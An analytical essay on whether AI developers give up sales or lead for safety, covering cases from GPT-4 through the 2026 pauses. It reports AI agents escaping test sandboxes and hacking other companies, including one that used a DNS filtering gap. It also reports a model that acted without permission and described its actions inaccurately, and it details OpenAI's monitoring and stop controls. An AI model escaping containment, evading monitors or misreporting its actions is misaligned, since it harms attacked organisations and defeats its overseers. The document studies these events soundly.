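OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. According to the model's system card, the company spent much of that time on safety research, risk assessment and repeated improvements. More than 50 outside experts tested early versions for dangerous behaviour, so they can confirm that the testing happened.

It is less clear that GPT-4 was ready to sell in August. The extra training that taught it to refuse harmful requests also made it better at following ordinary ones, so OpenAI was finishing the product as well as making it safer. OpenAI lost little by waiting, because it had no close rival. It launched ChatGPT on an older model in the meantime, and Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4. By then, Microsoft had been running GPT-4 in its Bing search engine for about five weeks.

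OpenAI also asked forecasters how the release might speed up the race between developers. The forecasters predicted that delaying another six months would slow the race, but OpenAI went ahead in March. No developer had a safety framework at the time, so OpenAI had made no promise that applied to the decision.

Anthropic's use of ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is stronger evidence of a safety motive. The company acted on ambiguous test results, before anyone had used a model in a biological attack. But it sold the model from the first day, so it bore the cost of the safeguards but not of a delay.

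In his October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints in full, Amodei wrote that the filters still blocked many harmless requests after months of work. Biologists joked about how restrictive they were, and competitors advertised their own models as more permissive. He called this very painful for a company that wants customers in biomedical science. Users can confirm part of this account because they see the filters refuse their requests, but outsiders cannot inspect the security around the model's weights. Anthropic had narrowed that part of the standard eight days before the release.

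OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later. During those two months, Anthropic bore the burden of its filters while rivals sold models of roughly similar general ability without equivalent ones. This nearly fits the unconditional version of the claim, though OpenAI had judged that its models were below its own threshold, and the burden on Anthropic was modest.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice delayed gpt-oss, its first open-weight model in several years. Altman's reason for the first delay, in June, concerned quality. He said the model needed more time because the research team had done something unexpected and impressive. On 11 July, days before the new launch date, he postponed it again for more safety tests, saying the company could not take the weights back after release. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late.

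The second delay had a good safety reason, since a developer can add a filter to a model it hosts but not to copies on other people's computers. The delay lost OpenAI some attention but very little revenue, because it was giving the weights away. METR's review gives some outside confirmation that OpenAI tested the model for harmful uses. OpenAI may also have delayed partly to compare well with a strong open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on the day of Altman's announcement.

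### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to offer it to the public. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, put the number of early partners at about 50. Many of those who joined later maintain software that other organisations rely on, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

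Anthropic said its own tests of Mythos had found critical flaws in every widely used operating system and web browser, and that 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which had early access, found that the model succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time. The magazine judged the danger real but more limited than Anthropic had implied.

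On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. The company kept a less restricted version, Mythos 5, for a small group of defenders.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calvin had criticised Anthropic's response to the leak of its draft AI bill. In his October reply, Amodei listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially and made AI safer. According to Amodei, Anthropic first had models of this class in February, and releasing them to everyone would have been "much more economically rational". He wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

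#### Doubts about the reason and the length

Four months probably overstates the delay for safety. Developers need some weeks to test any finished model before selling it, and Amodei did not say when Mythos would otherwise have been ready. Anthropic was able to supply it to outside organisations by April, so two of the four months were fairly clearly a delay for safety. Fortune (2026) learned of the model from a data leak in March, which confirms that it existed by then.

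Critics suspected that Anthropic restricted access because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, noted in May that problems with the reliability of the company's services were strengthening this suspicion. Anthropic said that safety was its only reason for restricting access. A shortage would not explain why it chose organisations with important software to defend, since it could have rationed access by price or with a waiting list. But a shortage could have made the decision easier, and it would have reduced the revenue Anthropic gave up, because a company loses no sales by turning away customers it cannot serve.

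Others saw the restriction as publicity. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, complained that Anthropic had added some guardrails, released the model anyway and "played the media like a fiddle". He compared the episode to 2019, when OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 as too dangerous. The comparison is unfair because an independent institute had measured what Mythos could do, and because Anthropic had said in April, in a statement Willison quotes, that it eventually aimed to let users deploy such models "at scale" once it had better safeguards.

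It is harder to establish whether the safeguards were good enough in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The release came just over a week after the company filed confidentially for its share sale. Anthropic told Fortune that it was confident in the new guardrails. It also said that government bodies, private groups and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that broadly unlocks a model's blocked abilities. Nobody could compare that result with a limit set in advance, because the company's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

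The blog Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, despite the restriction. The blog also compares the dates of Anthropic's public warnings about AI with those of its product launches and financing. It finds that each warning came close to a launch or financing, though the writer concedes that he cannot prove anyone planned this. Anthropic released models and raised money so often in 2026 that most dates were near one or the other.

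Even on a sceptical view, Anthropic kept Mythos, a valuable product, from most customers for about two months because of test results alone. That counts against the evidence-dependent version, in which a developer waits for a real accident before taking a danger seriously. The case gives less support to the unconditional version, because by Amodei's own account no rival had a comparable model during most of the delay. Anthropic's policy also did not require it to hold Mythos back, so the company was not keeping a promise.

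Defenders did benefit from the delay. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some of the partners found at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July. The partners counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many have been fixed. The consultancy Booz Allen said one analyst using Mythos reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that had previously taken a larger team several months.

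### What the Mythos delay cost

Amodei gave no figure for the lost sales, but Anthropic's run rate, its current revenue expressed as a yearly amount, allows a rough estimate. Harris and Cho put the run rate at $14 billion in mid-February and more than $47 billion in early May.

The estimate needs three assumptions. The first is the length of the delay and the run rate during it. Over Amodei's four months, at an average run rate of $30 billion, about halfway between the two figures, Anthropic would have sold $10 billion of services. Counting only the two months from April, at $47 billion, gives about $7.8 billion. The second is how much an earlier general release would have added to those sales. There is no public evidence on this, so the table uses three values. The third is that Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve the extra customers.

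| Delay | Sales in the period | Lost if Mythos would have added 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four months at $30 billion a year | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Two months at $47 billion a year | $7.8 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.6 billion |

A loss of about $1 billion is large, but it is less than 0.1% of investors' valuation of Anthropic in November. If the company stood to lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe, the delay was worth it in money alone as long as it reduced the chance of one by more than 0.1 percentage points. The loss in sales may be lower, since some customers bought later instead. With no spare capacity, it may have been close to zero.

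The lost lead could have mattered more, but here too Anthropic gave up only part of it. A developer that withholds its best model from customers loses sales and some of its reputation for being ahead, but it can still use the model to build the next one. Anthropic kept using the withheld model in its own research. METR's November review, as summarised by Tech Trenches, found that about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks probably came from the company's own use of AI.

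### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its customers on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it. The concern was that users could get around the model's safeguards, so a count of withdrawals could easily include this one as another case of restraint.

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of US export restrictions. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the two models. Anthropic said that it had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying. An American official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the controls on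 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

Anthropic also disagreed with the order. It understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this method had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. The company lost nearly three weeks of sales of its newest models, but not by choice, so the case fails the third question.

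Anthropic's data retention requirement, a smaller detail in the statement, is better evidence of voluntary restraint. The company required 30-day retention of Fable customers' data to help it detect attacks on the safeguards, and said that this carried "real costs for us with customers". That claim is plausible because businesses often want suppliers to delete their data at once, and customers can confirm the requirement in their terms of service.

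### The two limits in the Pentagon contract

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. When the department later asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that the models available at the time were not reliable enough for such weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians, and that mass surveillance violated fundamental rights.

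These were flat prohibitions, the closest to a red line of the cases here. Anthropic based the surveillance limit on a principle but the weapons limit on how reliable current models are, so it could drop the weapons limit without contradicting itself once models improved.

#### What Anthropic stood to lose

The contract's maximum value was about 1.4% of Anthropic's yearly run rate at the time, but the threat to the rest of the business was much larger. On 27 February 2026, three days after Anthropic's new policy dropped its commitment to pause, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google both sell to the military, so his order, read literally, could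 have cut Anthropic off from much of its computing power, which those two companies supply.

Anthropic kept both limits and sued in two courts on 9 March. That month, a judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order and one form of the designation. In August, the judge made the ruling against the designation permanent. Kelley (2026) reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and treated the designation as unlawful retaliation (*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

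Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory change it through updates. The judges accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech, but found that the failed contract talks, not the speech, had caused the designation. The law firm, which criticises the ruling, warns that federal contractors may now have to report where they use Anthropic's products and stop using them on military work.

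Which court is correct about the cause matters a great deal for Anthropic's legal rights but less for the question of restraint, because on either account the company suffered for its position on the limits. If anything, the ruling against Anthropic makes its restraint look more damaging to the company, because that court attributed the penalty to the contract terms and not to what the company said about them in public.

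#### What followed up to December

By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other technology companies, including Google and xAI, for AI on its classified systems. In September it was about to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. That day the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC, "They're definitely supply chain risks" (transcribed in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

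Other parts of the government kept buying. Unwire.hk reports that Anthropic gave approved cybersecurity teams in the American public sector access to Mythos 5.2 at the start of December.

Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in missed business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which relays Reuters and Al Jazeera. No court has assessed that figure. Harris and Cho think the financial effect might not be significant, and the company's run rate more than tripled between February and May. But whether restraint counts as costly depends on what the company could expect when it decided, and in February Anthropic could not have known that a judge would block the broadest parts of the order within a month. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic's public stance "could have seriously damaged the company's future".

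OpenAI, which made its own agreement with the Pentagon, now says its contracts contain much the same limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles published in July that bar mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Anthropic's stand may have made it easier for a rival to ask for such terms, as Amodei's Race to the Top would predict. The Pentagon may also have objected less to the limits than to a supplier that defended them in public, or OpenAI's wording may leave the military more room. Settling this would require the contracts to be public.

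This is the best-documented of the six cases, with court records on both sides, and Anthropic held its position while competitors took the work. It supports the claim about catastrophe only indirectly. Mass surveillance by an American agency would not destroy Anthropic, so fear for its own survival cannot explain that limit. Conviction, staff opinion and reputation explain it better. The case shows that a developer can keep a simple, public prohibition under severe government pressure. Anthropic did so in the same week that it dropped a more complicated promise because of pressure from rivals.

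MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which 17 former national security officials argued that no company can ensure its products are developed safely if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation. If other developers agree, Anthropic's restraint could make them less likely to show restraint themselves.

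| Case | Ready to sell? | Cost to the developer | Reason | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2022 to 2023) | Partly | Small, with no close rival | Safety and product quality | Outside testers |
| Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 (May 2025) | Yes, and sold at once | Modest but lasting | Safety | Filters visible, security not |
| OpenAI's open-weight model (2025) | Probably by July | Very small | Quality in June, safety in July | METR reviewed the test method |
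| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | By April | Perhaps $0.4 billion to $2 billion, and some lead | Mainly safety; capacity may have helped | Danger confirmed, start date not |
| Pentagon limits (from February 2026) | Already in use | Potentially very large, so far much smaller | Reliability and civil rights | Court records |
| Claude Fable 5's suspension (June 2026) | Already on sale | Nearly three weeks of sales | Government order | Both sides |

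### What restraint earns in return

The costs in these cases do not account for what a company gains by holding back. The clearest gain was in customers. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, according to Harris and Cho. They also write that OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon reportedly led users to uninstall ChatGPT. Free downloads do not directly replace a lost contract, but some of those users go on to pay.

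Restricting a release can also be effective advertising to large customers, whatever the company's reason for the restriction. Lee describes how news of Mythos's limited release drew attention across businesses and governments. Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to the model when nobody else could use it, and some of them have since described publicly how useful it was.

Amodei stresses recruitment more than any other benefit, though he has given no numbers. Staff who joined because of a company's principles may also leave if it abandons them, so Anthropic could have lost people it would have struggled to replace if it had given in to the Pentagon.

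Goodwill from governments is less dependable. Anthropic worked with American officials on the release of Mythos 5 and on testing Fable 5's safeguards, but the Commerce Department restricted both models three days after the launch. Former officials' support for Anthropic has not yet changed the outcome in court.

If a developer would lose these gains by breaking a limit, they count toward R, the penalty from other people's reactions. They make restraint more likely, but they also make it harder to attribute that restraint to fear of catastrophe. A company earns them only when people hear about what it gave up, so the cases outsiders can confirm are the ones that publicity and customer goodwill could most easily explain. A delay that a developer never mentioned would be better evidence of fear, but outsiders would not know about it.

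## Pauses and stricter rules after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. By 18 September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their most valuable work before the end of the year.

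### OpenAI's pauses in August

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. In early August, its tests showed a large advance in hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. At that level, its Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

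Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. Right after the Hugging Face attack, the company had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It had also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it studied smaller ones.

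Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. It was the first time the framework's strictest promise had come close to applying, and OpenAI seems to have largely kept it. OpenAI let some Astra training continue, but only where the new security controls were in place, which fits a rule that requires a halt until adequate safeguards exist. A significant number of other Astra projects were still paused on 18 August. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, told reporters that staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

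The promise did not delay the product for long. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than a month after its first warning, and confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. The framework permits such a release if safeguards reduce the risk enough, and OpenAI decides whether they do. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. The institute ran these tests in simulation, so they show what the model was inclined to do but not that it would have succeeded against real systems.

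#### The new monitoring

The most expensive lasting change was probably the monitoring. OpenAI had already monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

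OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. News reports often left out that the figure applies only to those models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts it at about 20% "of compute overhead", and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a 20% rise in overhead during development. The increase in the company's total computing must be smaller. If half of its computing power went to running monitored models, for example, the monitoring would add 10% to the total. That would still be a heavy recurring cost, and OpenAI said it would not pass the cost of monitoring on to customers directly.

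### The rewriting of the Preparedness Framework

On 18 August OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company's reason was that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI itself put it more mildly, saying it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release and better reflect what future models can do.

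OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the start of December, so outsiders cannot yet compare it with the old one. The new text may be stricter, because the 2025 framework says much more about releasing models than about training them, and the July incident happened inside the company, in a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. But it could also be looser. OpenAI decided to revise its strictest limit in the same month that the limit first applied, and Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment in February when its own models were nearing a limit. Readers can judge which way OpenAI has gone by whether the new text keeps the duty to halt development at the critical level, moves the threshold or leaves the decision to the company's judgement.

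OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is the closest thing to a replacement so far. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use the model for real work, the model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, so OpenAI has to depend more on it behaving as intended. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of frontier models that have access to tools.

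日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese summary, describes a new central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop. The models also stop if the control fails. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and the internal Safety Advisory Group decides when staff disagree.

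The company also requires safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. But whether a model meets the standard is mostly a matter of judgement. At each stage OpenAI asks whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access, and it will pause training or hold back a release "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". This describes the company's current practice but does not commit it to a limit that an outsider could check. The old critical threshold allowed such a check, although it was vague.

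### The eleven days in September

The August controls failed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, with no access to the real one. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The company stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert.

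If the alert had the highest priority, the delay was far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August. The 35-second control would have helped only a little, because it starts when somebody gives the order, and most of the delay probably came before the order.

OpenAI first stopped only the affected run. It then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" (inference means running a trained model) for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had carried out further attacks on the system itself. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an eleven-day pause according to *Nach Hacks*, a report by the Swiss news agency AWP. The complete stop may have been a few days shorter, since OpenAI decided on it only after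 stopping the first run.

During the pause, OpenAI had its own AI agents look for ways out of its training systems. It had cut many internet connections after July but left some services connected, for example to collect measurements and check identities. The agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then began training its frontier models with no internet access. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities, which the agents had either missed or which had appeared since their search, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

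This looks like a real response to danger. OpenAI stopped work on all its best models, when it could have repaired one filter and restarted the run, and it looked for other faults and found many. The pause did not extend to sales, however. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that in the same days the company released two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and that a spokesperson said more would follow soon.

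### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

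Jain described a trade-off behind the fault. Earlier models tended to give up when a task became difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent, but a model that tries harder to finish a task is also more likely to ignore its restrictions. OpenAI had found something similar in July with a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

This decision comes closer than any other OpenAI made in these months to the costly restraint that matters most for the claim. OpenAI withdrew a scheduled product because of its own tests. It did so without a clear rule requiring it to, since no threshold in the 2025 framework covers a model that exceeds its instructions. Jain also pointed out that models released to users are held to a higher standard than those used inside the company.

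OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. A business that gives an agent access to its files wants it to ask before doing something drastic and to report truthfully afterwards. A model that does neither is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and one publicised accident at a customer could have cost OpenAI more than a missed month of sales. The loss was limited in any case, because GPT-6 Astra was on sale throughout and by November OpenAI had released its successor as GPT-6.2 Astra.

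### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced at the end of August that for several weeks it had paused its riskier training environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. It took a larger step on 30 November, eleven days after listing its shares, when Dario Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. That part contained two decisions that news reports often merged into one.

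In the first, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a very large body of data. The company wanted time to protect its weights better and make its models behave more reliably, and it promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

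The second decision applied to existing models. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic had postponed the general release of some advanced models because they did not meet the standard it considered necessary for more capable systems. Anthropic also limited internal use of one model while testing continued. That limit was stricter than the restriction on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept using in its own research.

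Anthropic said that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted the training delay. Some of the work it describes would take any company time. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and began replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. Amodei considered the number of issues typical of what AI-assisted searches were finding across the industry. If so, rivals that had not searched had similar issues, and Anthropic could be asked why it had not searched sooner.

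The pause in development was partial. Amodei acknowledged in his notes that smaller research projects were continuing. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that these would make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it. Anthropic had announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, on 9 November, so it had new products to sell when the delay began.

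#### Whether anyone can check it

One criticism is that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay. Training runs take place inside private data centres, and outsiders knew the original schedule only from the company. The public could not tell if Anthropic had been unready to train in November for ordinary reasons, such as unfinished computing clusters, and had presented the delay as caution.

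Anthropic now has shareholders, and a listed company that misleads them about its next product, or makes a false statement in a prospectus, risks lawsuits and action by regulators. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay. The legal risk is much weaker evidence that the company gave the true reason for it, because it would be hard to prove in court that a stated motive was false if the company really did the work it described.

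Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access much like that of employees. They could see whether a large run had started and whether the teams had been ready to start it in November. They would be most useful if they were free to publish their findings, including those that embarrassed the company.

### What Meta, Google and OpenAI did meanwhile

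On 5 August, Meta disclosed that a Muse model had hacked another company. Irregular, the firm testing the model, had set up the test wrongly and given the model access to the internet. In September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay might have hurt Meta, which was behind the leaders and needed a strong product, but a company that is behind also has the most reason to attribute a delay to safety.

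Google took longer to disclose that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed the attacks on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. They were apparently simpler than the one on Hugging Face, but they came first, and prompt disclosure might have led other developers to check their test environments before July.

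Google then released Gemini 4 Neon during Anthropic's six-week delay. The release tests the rival-dependent version of the claim, that a developer keeps its limits only while its rivals keep theirs. It would be slight evidence against this version if Anthropic completed the delay anyway, and evidence for it if Anthropic cut the delay short. Neither result would be decisive, because a six-week delay with existing models still on sale is much easier to complete than an open-ended pause.

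Within hours of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded with a joint statement proposing adjustable limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a defined level. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they argued that common standards would let companies keep improving their models without putting the more careful companies at a disadvantage. They cited OpenAI's own pause as an example, saying the company had accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

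To set common limits, developers need a shared measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. He conceded that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own values, but they come from its internal code, so others cannot verify them. A rival that wanted to hold back only if OpenAI did would therefore still have to trust OpenAI's own report that it had done so.

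The two companies each paused alone and then asked for rules that would bind the others. This would make sense if each pause hurt the company that made it and each company feared that it could not sustain many more. It would also make sense for a company that had already paid for safeguards and wanted its competitors to have to pay for them too.

### What the pauses cost

The pauses differed a good deal in what they interrupted:

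| Step | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning of models meant for release, and Astra work below the new security standard | Smaller runs, and Astra work that met the standard | Two weeks for the main pause; some work longer |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Sales, and the release of two other models | Up to 11 days |
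| GPT-6.1 Astra | The release planned for October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Until its successor came out in November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next generation, and general release of some advanced models | Sales of existing models, and smaller research projects | At least six weeks for training; no fixed end for releases |

In every case the developer kept selling its existing products. It therefore mainly lost time, which would reduce its revenue only later, if a competitor released its next model first. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Amodei of "costly delays", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but neither gave a figure.

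According to Amodei, the leading American companies are often a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead if it stopped all work for six weeks. Anthropic's six-week pause probably set it back less than that, because it did not stop all work and OpenAI had just been through pauses of its own. The 100 or more people who changed jobs may matter more than the delay, because they will be missing from the teams that build models after training resumes.

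#### The share price

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay. The company was then worth around $1.3 trillion, so the rise was worth roughly $90 billion. If the delay had caused the rise, shareholders would have gained from the restraint, and Anthropic would have had a purely financial reason to hold back.

One morning's trading can't establish that. Anthropic's value had reached $2 trillion on its first day and fallen by about a third in less than two weeks, so a 7% move was not unusual. Over the weekend, rumours had circulated that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown, but traders who believed them might have bought shares because of them. Funds that track a share index also have to buy a newly listed company's stock when the index adds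 it, regardless of that day's news. To the extent that investors already expected the delay, the share price reflected its cost before the announcement.

The essay also called for laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors, which could be worth more to the company than six weeks. Even a rise clearly caused by the delay would not show what the directors had expected when they decided on it. Anthropic's prospectus had warned of the cost of safety work, and the directors could reasonably have feared that new shareholders would dislike a product delay.

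### Danger or public attention

All three versions of the claim predict restraint after an accident when rivals are also holding back, so most of these steps do little to distinguish between them. They do count against the most pessimistic view, that developers never give up anything they could sell. But in the summer of 2026 the danger became visible to the people running the companies at the same time as the companies came under close public scrutiny, and either change could have produced the pauses.

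One way to separate them is to look for restraint before the public knew of a problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a small example. The company had let some employees use a model trained to work for long periods, and it paused access after the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. Nobody outside OpenAI was demanding that pause, which came before the company announced on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. However, the pause affected only a limited internal trial, so OpenAI gave up little, and the only account of it comes from OpenAI.

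The emails that The New York Times described suggest that private knowledge of a danger was not enough to make OpenAI act, because its executives put the release date ahead of employees' warnings about monitoring. In August the company extended its monitoring to all tool use in the training and testing of its more capable models. Employees had already told its leaders what was missing, and the company could have made the change earlier, but it did so only after an accident, when the danger was much harder to dismiss and outsiders were asking questions.

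OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. That could well be true of the work on Astra, which began with a test result and which the framework required. But OpenAI also has an obvious reason to say so, because it makes the safeguards look planned. Since January, California has required OpenAI to follow its own framework, so ignoring the rule for the critical level would have risked a penalty in addition to catastrophic harm.

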